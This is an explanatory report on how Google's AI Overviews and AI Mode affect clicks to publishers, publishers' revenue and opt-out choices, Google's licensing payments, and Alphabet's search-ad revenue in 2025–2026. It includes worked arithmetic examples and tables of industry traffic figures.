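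The experiment found no sign that overviews led people to search more. Over two weeks, people who used Google as usual made an average of 98 searches, and people who saw no overviews made about 93. The margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so overviews could have had some effect on how much people searched. But any extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches for which Google had an overview, people who saw it made about 16 organic clicks, compared with 23.5 for those who didn't. Two weeks is too short to tell whether overviews gradually bring people back to Google more often.

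Reid's claim could be true even if overviews reduce clicks substantially. If searches grew by 19 percent because more people got online or Google added new ways to search, while overviews cut clicks per search by 16 percent, total clicks would stay about the same. Without the overviews, websites would have received about 19 percent more clicks. An experiment can detect that loss, unlike a comparison with last year.

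Some kinds of website could also lose many visits while the total stayed stable. Visits from Google Search to publishers worldwide fell by about a third, according to figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic, cited by Search Engine Journal. Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic and said that people increasingly chose forums, videos and podcasts, which is consistent with the results for Reddit.

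Chatbots probably also account for some of the decline. Shi and colleagues compared US households that started using ChatGPT with households that started later. Between 20 and 30 weeks after starting, the first group made about 39 percent fewer searches with Google, Bing and Yahoo than before. ChatGPT replaced few of the lost visits, because only 5.4 percent of its sessions led to an outside website. Households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole fall, but publishers can't assume that AI Overviews account for every visit they have lost from Google.

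In July 2026, Nick Fox, a senior Google executive responsible for search, said AI features alone were sending websites "billions of clicks" every week and Google Search as a whole was still sending billions every day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says It Sends Billions Of Clicks To Web Through AI Search* (2026) noted that he didn't claim Google was sending more clicks than before. Southern's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (2026) pointed out that outsiders can't check either number. Neither number includes the clicks people would have made without an overview.

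Individual sites can sometimes get a better idea of how many clicks AI answers send them. One site that opted out of Google's AI features estimated that they had been sending it 21 percent of its clicks, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. Its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out, so part of the 21 percent may have come from people who would have found the site anyway. This is only one site, but it suggests that links in AI answers can matter a lot to some websites even if they bring little traffic on average.

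Google has also changed those links since the experiment. Search Engine Journal reported that Google announced five updates in May 2026, including links next to the sentences they support and suggested related articles at the end of many answers. These could bring back some of the lost clicks, but Google published no figures on their effect. Google could measure the effect far more precisely than outsiders can by hiding overviews from a small random share of its users. Agarwal told Seufert that Google must already have run such a test internally.

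## What lost visits cost publishers and what choices they have

When someone reads an AI answer instead of opening a website, the site's publisher loses whatever the visit would have earned. Page ads pay for each view or click, so the publisher loses that income immediately. It also loses affiliate fees, the commissions shops pay on sales that start with a link on the site. Subscription income falls more slowly, because existing subscribers keep paying while fewer new readers arrive to replace those who cancel.

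A hypothetical recipe site gets 100,000 visits a month from Google. Its page ads bring in $30 per 1,000 visits, or $3,000. One visitor in 100 buys something through its links, for an average commission of $2, which adds $2,000. One in 2,000 buys a $40 subscription, which adds another $2,000. The site's revenue is $7,000, and it spends $6,000 on writers, photographs and hosting. If its visits fell by 16 percent, roughly the effect of overviews across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, its revenue would fall to $5,880. Its costs would stay the same, so a monthly profit of $1,000 would become a loss of $120.

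Many of the sites cited in AI answers depend on ads. In March and April 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found display ads on at least 50.6 percent of the pages that overviews cited.

### Traffic since 2025

Digital Content Next (DCN), a US trade association for online publishers, compared eight weeks in May and June 2025 with the same weeks of 2024 and found that median traffic from Google Search was down 10 percent. DCN's chief executive, Kint (2025), wrote in *Facts* that this widely quoted drop came "over just eight weeks", which could be misread as a sudden fall within that period.

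The data cover only 19 companies, according to *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* (Tobitt, 2025). Digiday reported that the median fall was 7 percent for the 12 news brands and 14 percent for the seven others, and that losses outnumbered gains two to one.

Later figures vary much more. Tobitt's *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (2026) and Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026) give figures from Chartbeat, the web-traffic company. Tobitt's *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’* (2026) gives figures from Similarweb, and Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (2026) gives those of Ziff Davis, a large online publisher.

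| Source of the figures | Websites | Period | Change in visits from Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | More than 2,500 publisher sites | Year to November 2025 | –33% (US –38%, Europe –17%) |
| Similarweb | Top 40,000 US websites of all kinds | 2025 compared with 2024 | –2.5% (newspapers –11%, world news and media +4%) |
| Chartbeat | Hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | –40% |
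| Ziff Davis | Its own sites | Reported November 2026 | About –37% |

Chartbeat's 33 percent fall in the year to November 2025 probably overstates the long-term decline. Visits that month were only 21 percent below their May 2023 level, which implies that they were about 18 percent above it in November 2024. In the US, the same calculation puts them about 26 percent above it. The presidential election in November 2024 probably brought many extra readers to news sites. The 40 percent fall to July 2026 has no such explanation, and Chartbeat found that it was twice as steep as the previous year's.

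Small sites seem to have lost the most. Over two years, Google traffic fell 60 percent at publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views and 47 percent at those with 10,000 to 100,000, according to Chartbeat data reported by Neowin.

AI Overviews may have sharply cut the Daily Mail's click-through rates while having little effect on its total traffic. According to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the newspaper's owner, DMG Media, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that AI Overviews had cut click-through rates by as much as 89 percent in 2025. Carly Steven, who runs the newspaper's search strategy, told Tobitt that the effect on total traffic remained small. Overviews appeared for only about 12 percent of the UK mobile search terms the newspaper tracked, excluding searches for its own name, and more than half of its users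 came to the site directly.

There is much less information about revenue. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* reported that publishers said they had lost 20, 30 and sometimes as much as 90 percent of their traffic and revenue in 2025. Those were the publishers willing to talk, so their losses may not be typical.

### How much of the fall comes from AI answers

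AI Overviews were already common in July 2025, so they can explain the fall over the following year only if Google showed them more often or people changed how they used them. Agarwal and Sen's estimate of 16 percent is for the whole effect of AI Overviews, compared with having none. Other causes probably account for a good part of the 40 percent fall Chartbeat reported, even if publishers lose more than the average website and even allowing for the growth of AI Mode.

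Changes to Google's ranking can also reduce visits to publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that visits from organic search to large news sites were stable until May 2024. They fell after Google introduced overviews that month and released a core update, a broad change to its ranking software, in August. Google also extended overviews to more countries in August, so the timing can't separate the effects of overviews from those of the update. A core update can greatly reduce a site's visits by itself. Reddit lost an estimated 25 percent of its monthly visits from Google Search after the November 2026 update, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*.

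Zhao and Berman found that direct visits, in which people type a site's address or use a bookmark, were already declining before overviews existed. Something else must have caused this decline, because someone who goes straight to a newspaper's home page never sees an overview.

Chatbots also take visits away. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 people who started using ChatGPT or a similar tool in 2022 and 2023, before overviews became a default part of Google Search. They searched as much as before for about five months, then their searches fell to 21.7 percent below their earlier average. Their traffic to the 500 largest websites didn't clearly change, but their traffic to the millions of smallest ones fell by 41.8 percent. Chatbots could therefore be part of why the small publishers in Chartbeat's data did worst.

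A site's click rate can also fall much more than its clicks do. Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, told Digiday that the click rate on one of its sites had halved in a year, but clicks had "held up reasonably well". Google was showing the site's links much more often, and the extra appearances brought few visits.

### Closures and layoffs

Individual cases show how serious a loss of search traffic can be, but they are weak evidence of what caused it. UCLA Anderson Review attributes Business Insider's decision to cut 21 percent of its staff to a 55 percent fall in organic search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. Google launched AI Overviews two years into that period. Digiday reported in December 2026, without giving a reason, that Business Insider was laying off another 25 percent of its staff in its third round of cuts that year.

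Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic", a phrase UCLA Anderson Review quotes without naming the speaker. The phrase could refer to traffic lost to ranking changes and chatbots as well as to AI answers.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue. It also reports that The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell 90 percent following the launch of AI Overviews. The timing makes AI Overviews a plausible cause of the drop, but Google's August 2024 core update also came soon after the launch.

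### Keeping a page out of AI answers

Until 2026, publishers who wanted to leave Google's AI answers had to use its existing controls over snippets and indexing, which meant also giving up something in ordinary search. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a separate switch for AI answers, which the company began testing in June 2026 in Search Console, its free tool for website owners. The switch reached all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

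| Control | Effect on AI Overviews and AI Mode | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| "nosnippet" tag | Keeps the page's text out | The page's link appears without a text extract |
| "data-nosnippet" or "max-snippet" | Keeps out chosen passages or limits how much text Google can show | A shorter or less informative extract |
| "noindex" tag | Removes the page | The page disappears from Google Search |
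| Google-Extended | None | None |
| Search generative AI control (new) | Removes the site's text and links | No effect on ranking, according to Google |

Google-Extended limits the use of a site for training Gemini models and for answers in the Gemini app, but doesn't keep the site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode. According to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, the new switch does keep a site out of those answers but doesn't affect training. It also doesn't affect a site's participation in Google Ads, so a shop could presumably withdraw its pages from AI answers and still advertise in them.

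The switch works on a whole site or a section of it, such as one folder. UK regulators require Google to offer controls for individual pages by March 2027. Publishers can't choose between AI features, so a magazine that leaves AI Overviews because a short answer might replace a click must also leave AI Mode, where people ask broader questions. The Professional Publishers Association, a UK trade body, has asked the CMA to press Google to separate the two, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*.

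News sites may have more to lose by opting out. Google sometimes places Top Stories, its row of news articles, inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, found it there in 15.5 percent of the US trending-news results that included Top Stories, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*. The founder of NewzDash expects sites that opt out to lose those places, but Google hasn't confirmed this.

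### Why few publishers expect to opt out

The main weakness of the switch is that the AI answer stays on the page. If the invented recipe site opted out, Google could still use other recipe sites to explain how to poach an egg, and most people satisfied with that answer still wouldn't click. The site would lose its links in the answer and regain few of its lost visits. Opting out would hurt Google only if so many sites did it that the answers got worse, and no publisher has much reason to go first. Two competition researchers, Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, have also argued that an opt-out wouldn't protect publishers' business models, according to Search Engine Journal. Davies is a former Google software engineer.

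Publishers' experience with blocking other AI companies is also a reason for caution. From mid-2023 onward, about three quarters of the top news publishers blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Zhao and Berman estimate that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7 percent within six weeks. They found a similar but less certain fall in a panel that recorded only human browsing, so the lost visits probably didn't all come from crawlers. Their result predates overviews and doesn't cover Google's new switch.

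Publishers had said they needed click figures before deciding. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reports that Google began providing them worldwide at the start of December 2026, just before a UK deadline. Google says half of the sites that appear daily in AI features have a higher click rate there than in Search overall. International Business Times reported on a check of ten sites, where click rates averaged 2.7 percent in AI features and 7.1 percent in ordinary web search. A site's results could depend heavily on the kinds of pages it has, since the search consultant Lily Ray found rates of 13 to 21 percent on many login pages, free tools and giveaways, but close to zero on definitions and "best of" lists.

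Publishers can't tell from these figures how many clicks a site would get if it opted out. A publisher could find out by excluding one section for a few months and comparing its total visits from Google with those of a similar section. Dicker told Digiday that the new report was too cumbersome for decisions like this, partly because publishers have to export the data by hand, 1,000 rows at a time.

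Four people in publishing told Digiday that even low click rates wouldn't persuade them to leave. Some publishers now make money from being cited, by selling brands help with their visibility in AI answers. One executive told Digiday that brands are paying for "influence on the actual paragraph of the answer" rather than for visits. This may let advertisers affect the unpaid part of an AI answer without paying Google. Searchers wouldn't see a "Sponsored" label on that part, because Google labels only the ads it sells.

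### What Google pays publishers

A publisher cited in an AI Overview gets no share of the money Google earns from the ads beside it. Fortune reported that a Google spokesperson said so in October 2024, when the first ads went live inside overviews. Google has announced no change since. If an overview took its advice to vacuum a green pool from a pool-care website, and the reader clicked on an ad for a pool vacuum, the advertiser would pay Google, and Google would pay the website nothing.

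Google does pay some publishers under separate agreements. The main ones, as described by Digiday's *A guide to Google’s AI licensing programs for publishers*, by Google's vice-president for public policy, Erickson, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, and in the Polish article *Cztery główne programy licencyjne Google, do trzech tylko z zaproszenia*, are:

| Programme | Who takes part | What Google pays for | Payment |
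|---|---|---|---|
| AI Contribution Pilot | Mainly small and medium publishers | Material that significantly shapes an AI answer | Google's own estimate of its value |
| News AI Pilot | More than 400 news publishers | Wider rights for experiments such as article summaries and audio briefings | Negotiated |
| Extended News Previews | More than 5,500 European publications | Showing press content in Search, including its AI features | Terms not given |
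| News Showcase | More than 2,800 news partners | Preparing panels of articles for Google News and Discover | Fixed monthly fee |
| Content Offer Pilot | Owners of large specialist collections | Material that isn't public, such as code | Agreed fee |

The AI Contribution Pilot comes closest to paying publishers for the answers themselves. It seems to be a shift for Google. Digiday's *The Rundown* reported that in January 2026 the company was still unwilling to treat AI Overviews as a paid use of journalism. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported that it was paying roughly 100 publishers by September.

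A publisher can be linked in an AI answer and still earn nothing from Google's payment pilot. The pilot's help text excludes pages that Google uses only to confirm facts or add links after it has generated the answer, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tests Paying Publishers For AI Answers Via Search Console*.

Payments range from less than $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year. Digiday reports that for several small and medium publishers, they are less than 0.1 percent of advertising revenue. On the recipe site's $3,000 a month from page ads, that would be less than $3 a month.

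Participants see a monthly total but not how Google calculated it. Two of them told Digiday that joining was better than waiting for traffic to return, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. An executive whose company had not joined worried that Google could use small payments as evidence that it already compensates publishers. The News AI Pilot has raised a different concern because Google was asking publishers that join to give it broad rights over how it uses their content, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026).

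Google also offers publishers Offerwall, a tool that lets them ask readers for a small payment or show them a short ad in return for access to an article, as Axios' *Google's publisher salvo* (2025) explains. Offerwall doesn't help publishers earn money from readers who never leave Google.

### Whether links are a fair return

Google maintains that publishers already get something valuable. Erickson points to the prominent links in Google Search, including its AI features, and the visits they bring. Google has always shown ads beside organic results without sharing the revenue, and most publishers accepted this because the visits were worth having. Dividing the money fairly would also be hard when an answer draws on many pages.

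The case for sharing is that AI answers have changed this exchange. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews reduce organic clicks, but they detected no fall in clicks on ads. Contextual matching strengthens the publishers' case because the words that trigger an ad may have come from a publisher's page. David Buttle, who founded the publisher coalition SPUR, told Digiday that publishers should at least know when Google has used their content in an answer. Without that information, they can't judge whether the links they receive are a fair return for that use.

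According to Digiday, Google told UK lawmakers that an answer with no brand, link or attribution to a source doesn't attract copyright, but one that names its source might. If payment depended on that distinction, Google could avoid paying by leaving out the credit.

A share of ad revenue would help some publishers more than others, though. Google keeps ads out of overviews on politics and healthcare, and many other answers have no ads either. If Google shared only the income from ads inside its answers, a site that reviews pool vacuums might do well while a newspaper that covers elections got almost nothing. Paying publishers for what they contribute to answers, as Google's pilot does, would suit newspapers better, but only if the payments were much larger.

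## What AI answers do to Google's search revenue

Google doesn't share the income from ads beside its AI answers with the websites those answers cite, but it can still lose revenue if an answer earns less than the results page it replaces. In October 2026, Google told investors that AI Mode was earning less and that this had contributed to slower growth in search revenue. It did not say how much less, or how many ordinary searches AI Mode had replaced.

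### Four parts of search revenue

Google's income from search ads is the number of searches, multiplied by the ads shown per search, the share of those ads that people click, and the price of a click. Suppose 100 searches show two ads each on average, people click on 2.5 percent of the ads, and a click costs $1. Google gets five clicks and earns $5.00, or 5 cents a search. AI answers could push each part either way:

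| | How AI answers could raise it | How they could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | People ask new kinds of question and follow up on the answers | One answer replaces several searches |
| Ads per search | Google finds ads for questions that used to have none | An answer has fewer places for ads |
| Clicks per ad | The ad suits the person's needs more closely | The answer is enough, so nobody clicks |
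| Price per click | More advertisers compete for the same question | The visitor is only researching, so a click is worth less |

There is some evidence on the second row. In October 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that AI Max had "unlocked billions of net-new queries", according to AdExchanger's *Google Shakes Off Its Troubles And Outperforms On Revenue Yet Again*. He meant searches that particular advertisers had not been reaching. Some of those searches probably already had other companies' ads, and for them AI Max added competition rather than new places for ads.

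*Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) cites a study of almost 1,900 websites. In its US data, online shops earned about $0.89 in revenue per visit from a ChatGPT ad, compared with $2.45 per visit from a Google search ad. If visitors from AI Mode behaved like those from ChatGPT, shops could afford to pay only about 36 percent as much per click as for a search ad. AI Mode visitors may behave differently, though, because AI Mode is part of a search engine where people already go to buy things.

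### Alphabet's results in 2026

Alphabet reports revenue from search ads under "Google Search & other", which also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. Pichai said in the *Q4 earnings call* that this revenue grew 17 percent in the last quarter of 2025. In 2026, it grew 19 percent year over year in the first quarter, 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third.

Third-quarter search revenue was $63.35 billion, up from $56.57 billion a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). It made up just under half of Alphabet's revenue. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reported that analysts had expected $64.96 billion. Search revenue barely changed from the second quarter, when it was $63.27 billion, whereas Alphabet's growth rates imply that it rose by more than 4 percent between the same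 two quarters of 2025.

Growth of 12 percent is still fast for a business of this size. Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6 percent the next day, but investors were also reacting to its spending on AI, which had helped push free cash flow to negative $9.07 billion.

The figures for clicks and prices help to locate the slowdown. TechCentral.ie gives the growth in paid clicks for the second quarter, and Rijo gives both measures for the third from Alphabet's quarterly filing:

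| Growth from a year earlier | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Search revenue | 17% | 12% |
| Paid clicks | 13% | 8% |
| Cost per click | About 4%, implied by the other two | 4% |

Nearly all of the slowdown was in the number of clicks. At the same time, Google said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. If so, growth in paid clicks per search must have slowed by at least about five percentage points between the two quarters. Google was either showing fewer ads per search or getting fewer clicks per ad than its earlier trend implied.

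### How fast searches grew

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no figure for the five-year record. *Google'ın yapay zeka hamlesi beklenen getiriyi sağlamıyor* (2026), an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that Schindler announced a 12 percent rise in search volume. The article almost certainly should have said revenue.

The article gives 19 and 17 percent as the growth in search volume in the two previous quarters, but Pichai gave both figures for search revenue, the first in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) and the second in July. The October remarks quoted by Montti (2026), in *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, also use 12 percent for revenue and don't include a rate for searches. A column in Search Engine Journal says Google didn't give one.

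Search revenue grew by 12 percent, so whether Google earned more or less per search depends on how much the number of searches grew. If searches also grew by 12 percent, revenue per search stayed the same. If they grew by 20 percent, it fell by about 7 percent, and if they grew by 8 percent, it rose by about 4 percent.

Google hasn't explained how it counts searches in AI Mode either. The same column points out that if each follow-up question counts as a search, the total will rise as conversations get longer, even if people don't have more things to look up. Someone who replaces one ordinary search with a question and two follow-ups would then raise the total by two.

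### The causes Google named

Doug Anmuth, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, asked on the October call about the difference between growth in searches and growth in revenue. Schindler mostly explained why revenue growth had slowed since the second quarter. He said exchange rates were the largest cause, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads*.

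He then said that some retail advertisers in Asia and the Pacific had suffered because the European Union ended its customs exemption for low-value imports. Spending in media and entertainment, he said, had returned to normal after the football World Cup, which had more matches in June than in July. After that, he added that the growth in AI Mode searches "had an impact because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode".

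Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, gave another reason. Search growth had accelerated through the second half of 2025, so the 2026 figures were being compared with a stronger year-earlier quarter.

Even as the largest cause, currency probably explains less than half of the slowdown in search growth. The column in Search Engine Journal estimates its effect from Alphabet's total revenue, where currency added about one percentage point to growth in the second quarter and slightly reduced it in the third. That suggests currency accounts for one or two of the five points that search growth lost, unless search is much more exposed to exchange rates than the rest of the company. One point of growth was worth about $566 million in the quarter, so all the other causes together account for roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Nobody outside Google can say how much of that AI Mode caused.

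The click figures are another reason to doubt that currency explains most of the slowdown. Exchange rates change how many dollars Google gets for a click in India or Germany, but not the number of clicks. If currency were the main cause, growth in the cost per click should have slowed, but it stayed at about 4 percent while growth in clicks fell.

Schindler's ranking could still be correct. The retailers that cut back may have been buying cheap clicks, and losing those clicks would raise the average price per click and hide some of the currency effect. Rounding could hide up to about another point. But currency can't directly explain why clicks grew more slowly, so the other causes must have been important too.

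### Why overviews and AI Mode can earn differently

Google had earlier seemed to say that AI answers didn't reduce its revenue. At the company's annual event for advertisers in May 2025, Google's Shashi Thakur told reporters that AI Overviews produce revenue "at the same rate" as the same searches without them, according to Search Engine Journal.

This is consistent with what Schindler said about AI Mode. An overview appears alongside Google's usual search ads, while AI Mode replaces the whole page, including its ad slots. AI Mode also had no ads outside the US until 28 October 2026, after the third quarter had ended. If Google's figure for AI Mode is a worldwide average, it includes searches in many countries where Google could not have earned ad revenue from AI Mode.

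The two statements also seem to make different comparisons. Thakur compared the same searches with and without an overview, which is the right way to isolate its effect. Schindler said AI Mode earns less but, as Search Engine Journal noted, didn't say what he was comparing it with. If he meant the average ordinary search, part of the gap may come from the questions people ask. Someone who wants help understanding a poem is unlikely to click on an ad in either AI Mode or ordinary search. DonanımHaber attributes the gap to fewer ads and less revenue from each, which is plausible, but Schindler's quoted remarks don't include that breakdown.

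Thakur's claim is plausible for the time he made it. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no measurable change in sponsored clicks when overviews appeared, which is consistent with his claim. But Google published no figures, and overviews have since spread to more commercial searches, where Google has more revenue at stake. PPC Land (2026) reported that in July 2026 Schindler called the revenue from searches with overviews encouraging, which is a weaker claim than saying it was equal.

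Google's total revenue could also fall if people search less, even if revenue per search stays the same. Without an overview, someone who asks how to get a grass stain out of jeans might read a web page and then search for a stain remover, which would bring up ads. If an overview tells them to use vinegar, they may never make that second search. The first search could still earn what it used to, as Thakur said, but Google would have lost a chance to sell an ad.

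### When extra searches make up for lower revenue

Google says that most AI Mode searches are incremental, meaning that people would not have made them without AI Mode. To see why this matters, return to the 100 searches that earned 5 cents each. Suppose AI Mode searches earn only 2 cents and the total number of searches rises to 112. Revenue then depends on how many of the AI Mode searches replaced ordinary ones:

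| AI Mode searches | Ordinary searches they replaced | Ordinary searches left | Share of AI Mode searches that are incremental | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | – | $5.00 |
| 12 | 0 | 100 | 100% | $5.24 |
| 18 | 6 | 94 | 67% | $5.06 |
| 20 | 8 | 92 | 60% | $5.00 |
| 22 | 10 | 90 | 55% | $4.94 |

If none of the 12 AI Mode searches replaces an ordinary search, they add 24 cents to the original $5.00. If there are instead 18 AI Mode searches and six of them replace ordinary ones, the remaining 94 ordinary searches earn $4.70 and AI Mode earns 36 cents, for a total of $5.06. Total searches grow by 12 percent in both cases, but revenue grows by 4.8 percent in the first and 1.2 percent in the second.

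In the last row, Google loses money even though most AI Mode searches are incremental. If an AI Mode search earns 2 cents and an ordinary search earns 5, Google breaks even when 40 percent of AI Mode searches replace ordinary ones. If only slightly more than half of AI Mode searches are incremental, Google is certain to gain only if each earns at least half as much as an ordinary search. Google has published neither the exact share of incremental searches nor the revenue per search, so its claim doesn't establish that AI Mode increases revenue.

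The effect on revenue also depends on which searches AI Mode replaces. Many ordinary searches have no ads, so Google loses no ad revenue when people move those to AI Mode. But a search for a hotel or a new laptop may earn far more than the average. If the six replaced searches in the third row had earned 9 cents each instead of 5, total revenue would be $4.82 instead of $5.06.

Google describes many of the new questions as "upper-funnel", meaning that people ask them before they are ready to choose a product. It argues that these questions create more opportunities for ads over time. That may be true if someone who asks AI Mode how to start running later searches for shoes on Google. But if AI Mode also helps them choose the shoes, it may replace that later search.

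Schindler's explanation suggests that AI Mode has replaced some other searches. An extra search that earns only 2 cents still adds to revenue. Such searches can explain why revenue grew more slowly than the number of searches, which was Anmuth's question, but not why revenue growth slowed from 17 to 12 percent. If AI Mode contributed to that slowdown, as Schindler's answer implied, it must have replaced some searches that earned more.

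### What data would test the claim

Google could settle the question by withholding AI Mode from a small random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Suppose people without it make an average of 100 searches and people with it make 112, of which 18 are in AI Mode. Twelve of the 18 would then be incremental. Google could also compare ad revenue per person in the two groups to see directly whether AI Mode was making or losing money.

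The test would have to treat a conversation as a single search, or at least report results both ways, so that follow-up questions didn't inflate the number of new searches. It would also have to run for many months, because without AI Mode some people might gradually take their questions to ChatGPT, and Google would lose those searches. Shi and colleagues' finding that households searched much less after they started using ChatGPT suggests this is a real risk. Google is better off earning 2 cents from a search in AI Mode than losing it to a competitor, even if the search would have earned 5 cents on the old results page.

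Comparing the same people before and after they start using AI Mode would be easier but less convincing. Someone may try it because they are planning a wedding or moving house, and would have searched more than usual anyway.

Outsiders have only indirect evidence of how AI answers affect Google's search revenue. In the Pennsylvania and Northeastern experiment, people who had to use AI Mode for everything searched with Google less, but people who choose it may behave differently. In April 2026 Pichai said that people who love Google's AI features were "coming back to Search more". The features may be the reason, but people who already search a lot are also more likely to try a new search feature.

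### The comparison with mobile

Pichai answered concerns about AI Mode's revenue by comparing it with the shift to mobile phones more than a decade ago. He said Google was again concentrating on "building the best Search user experience, followed by monetization", according to Search Engine Journal. He gave no figures for the shift to mobile.

The comparison has some merit, because a new way of searching can evidently start with low revenue per search and still be worth a lot. When smartphones were new, advertisers generally paid less for a click on a phone than on a computer, partly because it was awkward to buy things on a small screen. But phones also let people search where they had no computer, and they became a very profitable part of Google's business as shops improved their mobile sites and Google improved its mobile ads.

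But unlike mobile search, AI Mode has no list of results for Google to put its usual text ads above. Phones also gave people new occasions to search, such as while standing in a shop. AI Mode mostly offers another way to search on a device they already had, so it is more likely to replace ordinary searches. People who don't like the ads in AI Mode can also take their questions to a rival chatbot.

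As people moved to phones in the early 2010s, Google's paid clicks grew quickly while its average price per click fell. In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, growth in clicks slowed while the price kept rising at about the same rate. This suggests that the immediate problem with AI Mode is too few paid clicks rather than lower prices per click. The evidence is weak because other causes affected the same figures, and Google doesn't publish separate results for ads in AI Mode.

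Google's costs are also growing quickly. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other capital projects in the third quarter, according to DonanımHaber. Much of that supports its cloud business rather than search, but writing an answer with Gemini presumably costs more than producing a list of links. An AI Mode search could therefore bring in as much revenue as an ordinary search and still make less profit.

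### Whether more ads can close the gap

Google plans to show ads in more AI answers. Schindler said its ad experiments had "shown promising results" but did not give the results.

Google has room to show more ads in AI Mode, since outside firms have found them on fewer than a third of the searches they examined. October's expansion to ten more countries should also increase AI Mode's revenue, because it had no ads there before, as long as the ads don't drive people away.

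Revenue is less certain to rise in proportion to the number of ads. In the example, AI Mode might earn its 2 cents by showing one ad per search, with a click rate of 2.5 percent and a price of 80 cents a click. Two more ads would triple this to 6 cents if people clicked on them as often as the first. But if the second ad had a click rate of 1.5 percent and the third 1 percent, AI Mode would earn only 4 cents, still less than the 5 cents from an ordinary search.

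Even so, suppose each AI Mode search earned 4 cents. With 18 AI Mode searches, six of which replaced ordinary ones, total revenue would be $5.42 instead of $5.06. Although each AI Mode search would still earn less than an ordinary one, Google would earn more than it would without AI Mode as long as fewer than 80 percent of AI Mode searches replaced ordinary ones.

Google reports similar click rates for sponsored and organic products, but both rates could be very low, so the comparison doesn't show how AI answers affect its search revenue. That revenue also depends on whether advertisers find that the people who click buy enough to justify the price of the ads.

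Too many ads could also put people off AI Mode, especially for the research questions Google calls incremental, since people can easily stop asking questions they never needed to ask before. Google would then earn more per search but get fewer searches.

Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* (2026), an investment firm's note, takes the optimistic view that ads in AI answers are holding up well against those in traditional search, but adds that Google may need a few quarters to prove that the new formats can cover their costs. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* is more cautious, calling the October results the clearest sign yet that expanding search with AI will be complicated for Google. Both are reasonable readings of a single quarter in which several things changed at once.

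Fourth-quarter results may not resolve the disagreement. Ashkenazi expects a slightly larger drag from currency and another difficult comparison with 2025, so growth could slow further even if ads in AI Mode do well. Faster growth in paid clicks without a fall in their price would be better evidence, particularly if Google also published how many searches AI Mode handles.

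## How the advertising business could shape when and how answers appear

Google decides which questions get an AI answer, how much room ads take and which follow-up questions to suggest. These decisions can affect its income from AI answers before it chooses any ads. A company that depends on advertising might make them differently from one that cared only about searchers, even if advertisers had no influence on the wording of answers.

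### Brin and Page's argument

When Google was still a research project at Stanford University, its founders expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers" (Brin and Page, 1998). An appendix to their paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, gives an example from their prototype. When they searched for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that sold phone ads would have difficulty justifying that result to its advertisers.

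Their second example was a major search engine that didn't return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the airline's money. Brin and Page concluded that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want, although some companies would always pay to win customers from rivals or to promote something new.

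Ads on searches like the airline's later became a large business. Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engine Revenue from Navigational and Brand Advertising*, used search logs from a representative panel of US residents to estimate that 28 to 36 percent of Google's search revenue comes from ads on searches in which people have already named a company or website. Google normally lists the company's own site as well.

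### The economic reply

The usual reply is that a search engine with poor answers or annoying ads will lose users, and then the advertisers who want to reach them. The best evidence for this comes from Google. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the company measured what people learn from the ads they see. Google changed the number or ranking of ads for one group, typically for about three months, while another group saw the usual ads, and then showed both groups the same ads. If the first group still clicked less, its earlier experience must have caused this.

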